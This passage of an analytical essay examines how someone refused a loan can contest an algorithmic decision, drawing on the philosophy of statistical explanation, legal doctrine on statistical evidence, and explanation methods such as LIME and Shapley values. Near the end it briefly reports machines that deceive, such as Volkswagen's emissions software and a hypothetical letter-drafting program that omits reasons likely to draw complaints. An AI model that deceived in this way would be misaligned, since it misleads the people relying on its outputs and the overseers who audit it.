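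The prosecutor's reasons also conflicted with the record. He wrongly said that Wright had worked with one of Flowers's sisters and that another black juror was Flowers's aunt. Across the six trials, the state had used its challenges to remove 41 of the 42 black prospective jurors it could. The Court reversed the conviction on the combined evidence, and said that removing Wright might have been permissible in another context. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result, thought the case "likely one of a kind", SCOTUSblog reported. A comparator is seldom conclusive with people, because two people nearly always differ in some way that could explain the different treatment.

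### Testing the bank's letter

With the invented bank's formula, a comparator can match the applicant exactly in every feature but one. Suppose the bank's letter gives "too short a time in your job" as the only reason for refusing her. She then finds a customer the bank approved who has the same debt ratio, the same missed payments and the same one year in his job, but an income of 46 thousand.

| Case | z | Probability | Decision |
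|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant: income 40 thousand, one year in job | 0.2 | 0.55 | Refused |
| Income 46 thousand, one year in job | 0.5 | 0.62 | Approved |
| Income 40 thousand, two years in job | 0.4 | 0.599 | Refused |
| Income 40 thousand, three years in job | 0.6 | 0.65 | Approved |

This customer shows that one year in a job is not enough by itself for a refusal, but not that the bank's reason was false. The bank can reply that his higher income made up for his short time in the job, and its formula confirms this. If a human officer had made both decisions, he could have given the same reply, but she would have had no formula to check it against.

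To find out whether her time in the job made a difference, she needs to compare herself with an applicant who differs only in that respect. The bank would have approved her with three years in the job instead of one, so the stated reason passes this test. With two years, her score would have risen but stayed just below the threshold of 0.60. If she had tried only that case and looked only at the decision, she might have wrongly concluded that time in the job was irrelevant.

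An unchanged decision can mislead her in another way. A second bank might refuse anyone with less than two years in their job and anyone with more than one missed payment. If she fails both rules, her one year in the job is enough for a refusal, but changing it to three would not get her the loan because she would still fail the rule on missed payments. She would have to repeat the comparison on a file with no missed payments to see the effect of the job rule. Her time in the job would be a false reason if changing it never affected the score or the decision, whatever else was in the file.

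Researchers have turned both kinds of comparison into measurements. Sufficiency measures how closely the model's output stays the same when the model receives only the information that the explanation names, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when that information is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The result also depends on how the information is removed. If the bank deleted the job term from its formula, the applicant's z would fall from 0.2 to 0, and her case would look worse. If it instead replaced her one year with three, she would get the loan.

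Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test of an explanation depends partly on its claim, and the bank's six or seven words leave that claim unclear. If the bank means that it refuses everyone with one year in a job, the customer earning 46 thousand is a counterexample. If it means that the applicant would have got the loan after longer in her job, it is right. It might also mean that her job counted against her more than anything else. That looks doubtful, since her one year added 0.2 to her score while her debt ratio took off 1.8, although researchers disagree about how to measure a feature's share. American lenders must give applicants their principal reasons for a refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues read the law as requiring those reasons to be faithful. The applicant still can't test the bank's explanation until the bank tells her which of these claims it is making.

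## Can facts about similar people give a reason about one person?

Even if the bank's letter gives the true reason for its refusal, the applicant, who asked "why me?", can object that the reason is about people like her rather than about her. The bank estimates that 55 in every hundred people with her four features would repay, and nothing in her file shows whether she is one of the 55.

### Explaining one case by a rate

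Philosophers of science ran into this difficulty when they tried to explain single events by statistical laws. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished two kinds of explanation. In a deductive explanation, a general law and the facts of the case together make the event certain. For example, all copper conducts electricity and this wire is copper, so it conducts. In an inductive explanation, the law is only statistical. For example, nearly everyone who takes a certain drug recovers within a week and a patient took it, so he was very likely to recover. Hempel treated both kinds as arguments, as Salmon notes in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. On this view, a good explanation gives someone grounds to expect what happened.

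The bank can explain its refusal deductively, because its threshold and her score together make the refusal certain. That fully answers her if she wants to know how the refusal came about. If she wants to know why the bank doubts her in particular, it can offer only the default rate, and a 45 per cent chance of default is far too low for Hempel's inductive kind of explanation, which needs a probability close to 1. In Salmon's rival model, called statistical relevance, a fact helps to explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability, even if that probability isn't high. Her missed payments pass that test, since one fewer would raise her probability of repaying.

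Hempel also identified a problem he called ambiguity. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, illustrates it with Jones, a Texan philosopher. Suppose that most Texans are millionaires and most philosophers are not. One argument with true premises then explains why Jones is a millionaire, and another, just as good, explains why he isn't.

The same thing can happen to the applicant. Suppose the bank looks up 1,000 past borrowers with her four features. She then tells the bank that she missed both payments while she was ill and that she works on a temporary contract. The figures are again invented.

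| Group she belongs to | Borrowers | Repaid | Rate | Decision at 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four features | 1,000 | 550 | 55 per cent | Refuse |
| Same, and missed the payments while ill | 200 | 160 | 80 per cent | Approve |
| Same, and on a temporary contract | 40 | 20 | 50 per cent | Refuse |

Each row narrows the group above it. All three rates are correct and she belongs to all three groups, but the bank would approve her based on the middle rate and refuse her based on either of the others. Choosing which group's rate to apply to one person is called the reference-class problem.

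Hempel's remedy was a requirement of maximal specificity, which he defended in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968). Roughly, a rate explains a case only if nothing else we know about the case puts it in a narrower group with a different rate. This rules out the 55 per cent as soon as the bank learns about her illness. But the rule depends on what the person explaining knows, so a bank that never asks about illness can keep quoting 55 per cent. The rule also pushes towards smaller groups, which give poor estimates. In a group of 40 people, an observed rate of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 65 per cent, which could fall on either side of the bank's threshold. The narrowest group contains only the applicant, and it has no observed rate because she has never had the loan.

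She can still gain something by arguing about which group the bank should use. If the bank accepts that the second row is the right one, her illness is overruling evidence and she gets the loan, although all she has even then is a better rate for her group.

### Gatecrashers and buses

The difficulty often remains in court even when the rate is near 100 per cent. *A Ride on the Blue Bus*, a draft chapter on statistical evidence (Schauer, 2001), retells an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators but only 499 tickets in the box, so 501 people must have got in without paying. The organisers sue one spectator, and nobody knows anything else about that person. In a civil case they need only show that their claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 0.501. Cohen thought it would be profoundly unjust for them to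 win. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012), only ten of a thousand people bought tickets. The probability that a given person didn't pay is then 99 per cent, but it still seems wrong to convict someone on that alone.

The other standard example comes from a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*. In 1941 a bus forced a driver off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, at about one in the morning. She could describe it only as "a great, big, long wide affair". Rapid Transit was the only company with a licence to run buses on that route, but the state's highest court agreed that the case should not go to a jury, because a private or chartered bus could also have used the street. In the simplified version that philosophers discuss, the Blue Bus Company owns 90 per cent of the buses in the area and nobody can identify the one that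 caused the harm.

Most people who consider these cases won't hold the company liable, though they would on the word of an eyewitness who is right only 70 per cent of the time. Their objection therefore can't be that the probability is too low. Part of the discomfort is that the evidence fits everyone in the group equally well. The rodeo organisers could use the same proof against every spectator, and they would win even against the 499 who had paid. A court that relied on market share would make Blue Bus pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, including those its smaller rivals caused.

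### What the rate might lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal link to the event. In her version, a weaving taxi causes a crash, and Red Cab runs six out of ten taxis in town. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to him. If a party Red Cab gave its drivers that evening had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why one of its taxis caused the crash. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such link to the crash. Thomson does count some statistics as individual evidence. When a company's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the company's rejection of a particular candidate.

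She thinks the link matters because a jury that reaches the right answer without it is just lucky. She compares such a jury to a man who concludes that someone else's five tickets in a hundred-ticket lottery will lose. He is probably right, but he doesn't know that they will lose, and he still wouldn't know it even if the organisers had sold a million tickets.

By this test, a credit score can be better evidence than a taxi company's market share. A high debt ratio leaves a borrower less money for repayments and so can cause a default, and whatever made the applicant miss two payments might make her miss more. A score that relied on her postcode would be closer to the market share. But Thomson wants evidence that guarantees the conclusion, if only fallibly, and these causes hardly guarantee a default when 55 in a hundred such borrowers still repay.

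Enoch and colleagues use a different condition, sensitivity, which requires that if the claim had been false, the court would most probably not have believed it. If the bus had belonged to a rival, a decent witness would probably have said so. But Blue Bus would still have owned 90 per cent of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still have found against the company. They think courts should value sensitivity for its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. They argue that a parent choosing between two criminal justice systems for her children should prefer the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if the other's verdicts have a better claim to be knowledge. Incentives matter because someone outside the stadium who knows that 98 per cent of the crowd haven't paid, and that courts convict on such figures, can expect a conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so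 the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one.

The loan applicant's score would have been higher if she had paid on time, so the bank's rule gives borrowers a reason to pay on time. But if she had been one of the 55 who would repay, her score would probably have been the same and the bank would still have refused her.

Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, finds cases that these accounts get wrong. Suppose a witness falsely blames Blue Bus out of spite, and nobody has any sign that she is lying. Her evidence is not sensitive and has no causal link to the bus, yet a court may properly rely on it. Or suppose that people carry 100 televisions out of a shop during a riot, 99 of them stolen, and the police stop Joe, who is carrying one. If Joe stole it on impulse, he would otherwise have left empty-handed, and there would be no evidence against him. The evidence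 is sensitive, but nobody should convict him on it. A court also can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive until it has decided whether Joe did it. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, maintain that their account can handle the counterexamples.

Martin Smith's own proposal is to ask what would need explaining if the verdict were wrong. If a witness says it was a Blue Bus bus and it wasn't, something must explain the mistake, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo. If the only evidence was the 90 per cent figure, the mistake would need no explanation, because the bus would just be one of the other 10 per cent. Smith calls the kind of backing that the witness provides normic support, and would require it for any finding of guilt or liability. This requirement gives the expected answers about Joe and the spiteful witness, and a court can check whether it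 is met using only the evidence in front of it.

Police sometimes find a suspect only by running a crime-scene sample through a DNA database. Martin Smith's standard would block a conviction on that match alone, however long the odds against a coincidence, because an innocent person could match by chance, with nothing further to explain. Yet some courts have convicted on little more than such a match. Smith's test still fits the usual verdicts better than the one Enoch and colleagues propose. They give a better reason for adopting theirs, because they can point to incentives, while Smith admits that he has no worked-out account of why the law should care about normic support.

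On his test, too, the bank's refusal looks more like the bus company's market share than like testimony. If the applicant would have repaid, the bank has no mistake to explain, because it expected to refuse many people who would have repaid.

### Does individual evidence only hide its rates?

Schauer doubts that statistical and individualised evidence differ in kind. He imagines a blind passenger who testifies that the vehicle he heard was a bus. The testimony is worth something because most sounds like that one have come from buses, and Schauer argues that sight works in the same way. A witness's error rate is therefore a statistic like a bus company's market share, although nobody states it in court. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) quotes him as writing that apparently individualised analysis "is simply an aggregate of stereotypes".

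The unstated rate at which an eyewitness is right can be lower than the rate given openly in statistical evidence. Schauer describes a driver who says she read "Rapid Transit" on the side of the bus. Under cross-examination she admits that the night was foggy, the accident had knocked off her glasses, and the bus was at least 300 feet away. He thinks the court that rejected the evidence about the licence would almost certainly have let a jury hear her testimony.

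People also overrate such testimony. In an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 per cent of a town's taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. In 100 accidents that follow these proportions, she would call 12 of the 15 blue taxis blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. So when she says "blue", the taxi is green 17 times out of 29, or 59 per cent.

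Thomson can accept nearly all of this. She grants that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic, and that our confidence in a causal link may itself rest on statistics. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) similarly grants that all evidence relies on generalisations, but argues that some evidence helps to show that a defendant committed a particular crime at a particular time and place, while a profile shows at best that he committed a crime of that type. Schauer's argument shows that individual evidence also depends on rates and is not always more accurate. It does not settle whether a person can do more to challenge one kind of evidence than the other.

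### What each kind of evidence lets a questioner ask

Schauer's example of the driver in the fog suggests that cross-examination can change which group a witness is compared with. The jury might at first have taken her for an ordinary eyewitness, right perhaps 70 per cent of the time. Each admission moved her into a narrower group, of witnesses in fog, without their glasses, at 300 feet, who are right much less often. Enoch and colleagues point out that the reference-class problem arises for witnesses too, and cross-examination is one way to address it. Cross-examination can also remove normic support. Martin Smith observes that if a witness admits she is prone to colour hallucinations, a mistake about the bus no longer calls for any special explanation. A lawyer can get such admissions because the witness was there and can answer unplanned questions about that night, whereas evidence such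 as a market share provides no one to question about the accident.

A credit score has the same limitation. The applicant can ask whether the bank has her four values right, which past borrowers it compared her with, why it didn't narrow that group further, and how often it is wrong about people with similar scores. But she can't ask about her repayment or default on the loan, because neither has happened.

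Those questions are enough when an institution is pricing a risk. According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), Schauer thinks most people accept actuarial rates for car insurance as a fact of life. An insurer that charges a driver more because her group has more accidents doesn't claim she will have one, so she can't prove it wrong by driving safely for years. She can only challenge the group, the rate or the facts it holds about her. A price can also reflect uncertainty, unlike a verdict. Schauer notes that a statistician could settle the rodeo case by charging every spectator about half the price of a ticket, which would recover the organisers' loss. Courts almost never do this, and the 499 who had already paid could fairly complain if they did.

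People disagree about whether the same questions are enough for a finding of fault. Suppose a benefits agency accuses a claimant of fraud because 90 per cent of the claims from her block of flats have turned out to be fraudulent. She could confirm that her address and the rate are both correct and still be one of the honest tenth. The figure has no causal link to anything she did, it would be the same whether or not she was honest, and her innocence would need no special explanation. Schauer could reply that relying on an investigator's hunch might wrong more honest people than relying on the figure. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, the book that followed his draft, he argues that formulas often predict reoffending better than individual judgement. That is a serious argument about which method the agency should use across thousands of claims, but it gives the claimant nothing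 to answer, because the agency can't point to anything she did.

The loan refusal falls between these cases. The bank is making a prediction, and an accurate rate for a well-chosen group may be reason enough not to lend. But unlike the insurer, the bank has used the rate to make a yes-or-no decision. It could have lent her less or charged her more, but by refusing, it treats her exactly as it would treat someone certain to default. And if the bank calls her an unreliable payer in its letter, it has started to find fault with her, and she can fairly ask which payments it means and what it knows about why she missed them.

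## What do feature attributions and counterfactuals show about one decision?

When the bank's model is a formula with four terms, anyone who has the formula can see how the applicant's details produced her score. A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such list of terms. Researchers have therefore written programs that explain one decision at a time, mostly by running the model on altered versions of the person's file. Four common kinds are LIME, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactual explanations. They work on almost any model, including the invented formula, where a reader can check their results by hand.

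### How programs compute the explanations

To explain one decision, LIME makes many copies of the applicant's file with small random changes and runs the bank's model on each copy. It then fits a simple model, a weighted sum, to the outputs, and the weights are the explanation.

LIME would recover the bank's own weights for the applicant's score z. Her probability follows a curve, so LIME would find the slope near her file, where one more missed payment lowers the probability by about 15 percentage points and one more year in her job raises it by about 5. These weights describe the effect of small changes, not how much her two missed payments contributed to the refusal. They also depend on the units, so the weight on income would be ten times larger if the bank counted income in tens of thousands.

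Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide up the gap between the applicant's result and a baseline, such as the result for an average applicant. The program starts from the baseline values, switches the features to hers one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. The order can matter. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 30 per cent, half a missed payment and five years in the job, which gives a probability of 0.95. Switching to the applicant's two missed payments lowers the probability by 6 percentage points if that switch comes first, but by 20 if it comes last. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

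φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values, so the last bracket is the effect of switching feature i to the applicant's value after those in S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Four features give 16 sets to run, but 20 give over a million, so programs often run only a sample.

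The score z is a plain sum, so the order of switching doesn't matter. Each share is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. The share for her income is 0.05 × (40 − 50), or −0.5. This calculation assumes that the features are independent, or at least that the program fills in baseline values as if they were. Some versions instead fill in values typical of people who match the applicant on the features already switched. A feature the formula ignores can then get a share because it is correlated with one the formula uses.

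An anchor is a short rule that is enough to keep the decision the same. The program looks for conditions that the applicant's file meets and that nearly always lead to the same decision in altered copies of the file. The anchor's precision is the proportion of matching copies that get that decision. One anchor for her refusal is an income of at most 40 thousand, a debt ratio of at least 45 per cent and at least two missed payments. If the altered copies have no more than two years in the job, the precision is 100 per cent, because the best matching copy scores 0.4 and approval requires 0.405. If some copies have three years, the bank would approve some of them and the precision would fall. The rule omits her short time in the job only because the program did not test copies with longer times.

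A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest input that gets a different decision. Any one of these changes would get the applicant her loan:

- about 4,100 more income
- a debt ratio about 5.1 points lower
- one missed payment fewer
- just over one more year in her job

Many combinations would too, such as 2,100 more income with a debt ratio 2.6 points lower. Which change is "nearest" depends on how the program compares a year of work with a thousand in income. The income change is the smallest as a percentage of her present values, at 10 per cent, while the extra time in her job is over 100 per cent. But the extra year is the smaller change if incomes typically vary by 20 thousand between applicants and time in a job by six years. Huang and Grote note that people disagree about whether any measure of similarity makes sense here. Many programs also return a close alternative without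 establishing that it is the closest, according to Freiesleben and colleagues.

### The main reason depends on the comparison

The Shapley shares change when the bank compares the applicant with a different group. The groups below are invented, and their averages are for income, debt ratio, missed payments and years in job, in that order.

| Comparison group | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Years in job |
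|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50, 30, 0.5, 5) | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Approved applicants new to their jobs (48, 30, 1.5, 1.5) | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Long-serving employees (50, 30, 0.5, 10) | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

The factor that counts most against her depends on the comparison group, even though she and the model stay the same. It is her missed payments when she is compared with the average applicant, and her debt when she is compared with approved applicants who are new to their jobs. Comparing her with long-serving employees would even support the bank's letter, which blamed her short time in the job. If the comparison group had a debt ratio of 45 per cent, the share attributed to her debt would fall to zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same effect in neural networks, where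 a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

All these shares correctly explain why her score is lower than a particular group's, but she wants to know why the bank refused her. The average applicant scores 3.0 and she scores 0.2, so the first row divides up a gap of 2.8. She missed the bank's threshold by only about 0.2. Each share in that row is more than twice that shortfall, so bringing any one feature to the average would have got her the loan, and the ranking of the four features has little bearing on the refusal.

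### How often do the methods disagree?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They minded if two methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or showed the same feature pushing the prediction in opposite directions, but mostly did not mind if only the numbers differed. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

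Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a program that estimates Shapley values. One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and another had 20 features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. They measured how closely each pair of methods agreed on the order of the features, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative scores on multiple cases. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, perhaps because there were more features to rank. On images, however, LIME and the Shapley program agreed closely, averaging about 0.90 when both worked with the same regions of the picture.

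In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their answers cited the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third cited how well the explanation fitted their intuition. But an explanation that fits intuition is plausible and may not be faithful to the model. Of 14 participants who had faced such conflicts in their own work, 12 either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them. The sample is tiny, but nothing in the study suggests that the profession had an agreed procedure.

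Some of this disagreement is only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that two methods conflict only if they explain the same output, share a baseline and treat missing features in the same way. The most commonly reported disagreements don't meet these conditions. In the loan formula, for example, one of the six methods, the gradient, measures how steeply the output changes with each feature. For the score z, it gives the bank's weights, with missed payments first and debt last. Another method multiplies each weight by the applicant's value, which makes debt the largest item against her and puts income in her favour. The Shapley calculation, with the average applicant as baseline, counts her income against her. All three accurately describe the same formula, which anyone can read.

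A developer can therefore settle many disputes by checking the settings. That doesn't help the applicant much, because somebody still had to choose the settings, and a better method may not remove that choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, including a form of faithfulness.

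Agreement between explanation methods is not strong evidence either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, and the developer controls how much disagreement remains. A model trained this way may be easier to explain, but the bank could not present the agreement as independent confirmation.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

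Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most informative explanation, but a bank writing to someone who may challenge its decision has different incentives. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that such a bank can produce an explanation that suits it without lying. It can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and even the model, and defend each choice as reasonable.

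In their experiments on the German loan data, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for every individual. They also generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from a gradient-boosted model and tried them on a logistic regression, the same type of model as the invented bank's. Fewer than half worked on both models. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their Shapley explanations differed for one of those cases. On a breast cancer dataset, the Shapley explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same model trained on random labels, so a patient who received one could not have told whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

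These demonstrations use selected cases, so they don't show how often institutions exploit this freedom. Bordt and colleagues also conclude that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for a decision, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that no short summary is the only right one. Some summaries are still false. If the bank blamed the applicant's postcode, it would be wrong, because its formula doesn't use postcodes.

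Bordt and colleagues expect explanations of simple, readable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposing interests. The loan formula only partly supports their view. The bank can still choose which of several main reasons to give, but an applicant who has the formula can work out the others and ask why the bank left them out. With a complex model, she would have only the reasons the bank selected. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can make explanation tools give misleading results.

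A bank can mislead the applicant even while trying to help. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that choosing explanations because they are feasible and actionable makes manipulation possible, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Suppose the bank truthfully tells her that it would have approved her with a debt ratio of 39 per cent. This gives her something to do. But she can't undo missed payments, so a bank that mentions only what she can change will leave them out, even though they are her largest disadvantage compared with the average applicant. The advice also makes the refusal look like her problem to fix, and if one of the missed payments belongs to someone else with her name, it leads her to pay down debt when she should be checking her credit file.

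Counterfactuals are convenient for the bank in other ways. Huang and Grote observe that they take few resources to produce, are easy for laypeople to understand, and don't require the bank to reveal how its model works.

### What a clash with common sense would prove

The applicant might still find a fault in the bank's decision if an explanation made no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from the German loan data. Their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the loan amount a positive weight, although most people would expect a larger request to lower the chance of approval. The model was right 68 per cent of the time on data in which 70 per cent of the loans were good, so approving everyone would have been more accurate.

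Freiesleben and colleagues separate four levels of contestability to work out what such a clash proves. The levels run from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What it means for the applicant | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | She would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic | Her true features warrant a loan | Corrected records, or equally good models that disagree |
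| Somewhere contestable | The model makes a wrong decision about some file close to hers | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model gives a wrong probability for some file close to hers | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

If the bank has her features right, an epistemically wrong decision implies that the model is contestable somewhere, because her own file counts as close to itself. A model that is contestable somewhere is also inaccurate somewhere. Neither implication holds in reverse. Three theorems show that an explanation combined with a correct intuition establishes only that the model is contestable somewhere or that it is inaccurate somewhere, not that the decision is epistemically wrong.

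Theorem 1 concerns counterfactuals and the intuition that nearly identical people should get the same decision. If that holds for the applicant and her counterfactual, the model must be wrong about one of them, because it treats them differently, but it may be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a population in which each person has a single feature, a number from 0 to 1 that equals their true chance of repaying. The lender should approve people from 0.5 upwards, but its faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.20 could complain that a person at 0.26 got a loan. (The original example uses 0.25, which narrowly fails to change the decision.) But the lender should have refused both, so the model's mistake was approving the other person.

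The theorem assumes that the intuition is correct for this pair, which is hard to know. Any threshold separates some people who are almost alike, so even a perfect model treats them differently. If the model's estimates are exactly right for both the applicant, at 0.55, and a man who earns 4,200 more, the bank should refuse her and approve him. To show that they deserve the same decision, she would already need to know a good deal about their true chances.

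The conflict could still be useful in an argument with the bank. If the bank agrees that the two cases deserve the same treatment and stands by the approval, it has to withdraw the refusal. It may be reluctant to call a real customer's loan a mistake. If a computer made up the other person, the bank can reject the approval without calling any real loan a mistake.

Theorem 2 concerns LIME and the intuition that a feature should push the probability in one direction, for example that more income should never lower it. A weight with the wrong sign might only mean that LIME's simple model fits badly, so the theorem requires LIME's average squared error to be smaller than the variance of the weight times the feature across the altered copies. If the bank's model never lowered its output as income rose near the applicant's file, a falling line could match it no better than it matches a flat line,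 and LIME's error would be at least that variance. A smaller error therefore means that the bank's model violates the intuition somewhere near the file. The proof also requires the altered copies to stay close to the file and their features to vary independently.

An applicant who gets the weights without a measure of fit can't tell whether the theorem applies. Even if the theorem applies, the model's decisions may all be right. In the imaginary population, the faulty model gives someone at 0.6 a probability of 0.8, and its estimates fall as the true chance rises, but it still correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that person. The intuition can fail too, since a very high income sometimes goes with irregular self-employment.

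Theorem 3 concerns anchors and the intuition that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. Suppose everyone with substantial savings should get a loan, but an anchor shows that the model refuses nearly everyone who wants a long-term loan. If the share of altered copies with both substantial savings and a long-term loan request is larger than the share of exceptions the anchor allows, the model must have refused some people it should have approved.

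This theorem shows only that some nearby decision is wrong, but its assumptions imply that the bank's refusal of the applicant herself is wrong. The theorem assumes that the rule about savings applies to her, so if the rule is correct, she should have got the loan. The counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues avoids this conclusion only because the person in it falls outside the rule. The stronger conclusion does not make anchors more useful, because the applicant could reach it from the rule and the refusal alone. The dispute would then be about whether the rule is right, and a bank will seldom accept that one or two facts guarantee anyone a loan.

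The theorems also don't help when an explanation looks sensible but the model is wrong. Suppose the bank's formula gives a missed payment a weight of −0.6 when the correct weight is −0.3, and the rest of the formula is right. The applicant's score should then be 0.8 and her probability 0.69, enough for a loan. But every weight in the formula has the sign she would expect, and all four of her counterfactuals seem reasonable. The bank refused her the loan because of the error, and neither LIME nor a counterfactual would give her any reason to suspect it.

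Freiesleben and colleagues consider an error on some nearby case to be a weak signal, because most models make one. But their definition doesn't distinguish a model that is wrong about one nearby case in a thousand from a model that is wrong about half of them, and the second would surely meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard for a review. A single surprising counterfactual doesn't show which kind of model the bank has. To find out, someone would have to run the model on many files like the applicant's and judge the results by some independent means.

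## Can a model be cross-examined by testing it?

A bank can rerun its loan formula on the same applicant with one missed payment instead of two, or with any number of other changes to the file, whereas nobody can make a witness relive an accident without the fog. However, a model can't take an oath, and watching it for signs of unease reveals nothing. Courts that admit evidence from machines have therefore had to consider what could replace cross-examination.

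In 2003 officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the US-Mexico border, and prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States after a deportation. He said he had been on the Mexican side. One officer had taken a GPS reading and entered it into Google Earth, which put a digital tack on the map north of the border. A federal appeals court accepted that if a person had placed the tack, it would have been hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as true. Because a program had placed it, the court treated it like a physical object, and prosecutors only had to show that it was what they claimed it was.

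Roth (2017) argues in *Machine Testimony* that the comparison with objects is wrong. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and draw their own conclusions, but they can't tell whether a tack is in the right place by looking at it. They have to decide whether to trust its source, as they do with a witness.

Some defendants argue that the real witness is the programmer. Roth disagrees, because someone who writes a program doesn't observe the facts it later reports. Similarly, technicians who put a blood sample through a laboratory instrument can't say from their own knowledge whether the blood contained drugs. A programmer's evidence may still help a jury understand the result, much as it might help to know who trained an expert.

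### What can go wrong in a machine's claim

Roth describes three "black box dangers" of machines, which correspond to a witness's faults but are not quite the same.

A machine can be designed to deceive. Engineers at Volkswagen wrote software that reported misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. A machine can also learn to deceive during training. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it. In lending, the most likely case is a program that drafts refusal letters and leaves out any reason that tends to provoke complaints.

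A machine's output can also be accurate but misleading, which Roth calls inarticulateness. She imagines an eyewitness who says he is "damn sure", meaning about 80 per cent, while the jury takes him to mean 99. Cross-examination would reveal what he meant. Similarly, a bank may write that an applicant is "high risk", meaning a 45 per cent chance of default, and the applicant may read it as near certainty. Circumstances can also mislead, as when someone judges a room's temperature from a thermometer in front of an air duct.

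The third danger is analytical error. In Queensland, a "minor miscode" in a DNA program changed the statistics reported in several cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. Errors can also come from a wrong assumption, even when the code is right. Breath-testing machines use a ratio to estimate blood alcohol from breath alcohol, and some defence experts say the true ratio differs appreciably from person to person.

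Repeating a question sometimes exposes a liar, but it is useless against all three, because a program like the loan formula gives the same wrong answer each time. A tester has to change the inputs or compare the results with something outside the model to find the fault.

### Testing the process instead of the witness

Roth proposes safeguards for each stage of a case. Before any case arises, developers could test their software to industry standards, and a public committee could settle the most important assumptions, such as how uncertain a program must be before it calls a DNA sample inconclusive. Before a trial, each side could run the other's machine on inputs that fit its own account of events. Roth compares this with asking an expert hypothetical questions, and thinks it might be as important as reading the machine's source code.

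Each side might also have to disclose earlier runs. If the prosecution ran a DNA program several times with different settings, the defence would see every result, not only the most damaging one. When a fingerprint database returns the ten closest matches to a print from a crime scene, officials generally refuse to show the defence the matches they did not pursue. Under a similar rule for lending, a bank would have to disclose that it had scored an applicant with three models and used the only score that led to a refusal.

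At trial, a party could point to inconsistent results or a designer's bias, the judge could warn the jury, and the law could require supporting evidence when a result is close to a cut-off. Roth doesn't want courts to exclude all machine evidence, since it has generally made fact-finding more accurate.

American judges check whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it, and proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would extend that check to machine output offered without an expert. Roth considers such checks necessary but too weak. Developers often validate software under ideal conditions, while laboratories rely on it most for damaged or complicated samples. A program may also pass because it seldom implicates the wrong person, even if the odds it reports are wrong by several orders of magnitude.

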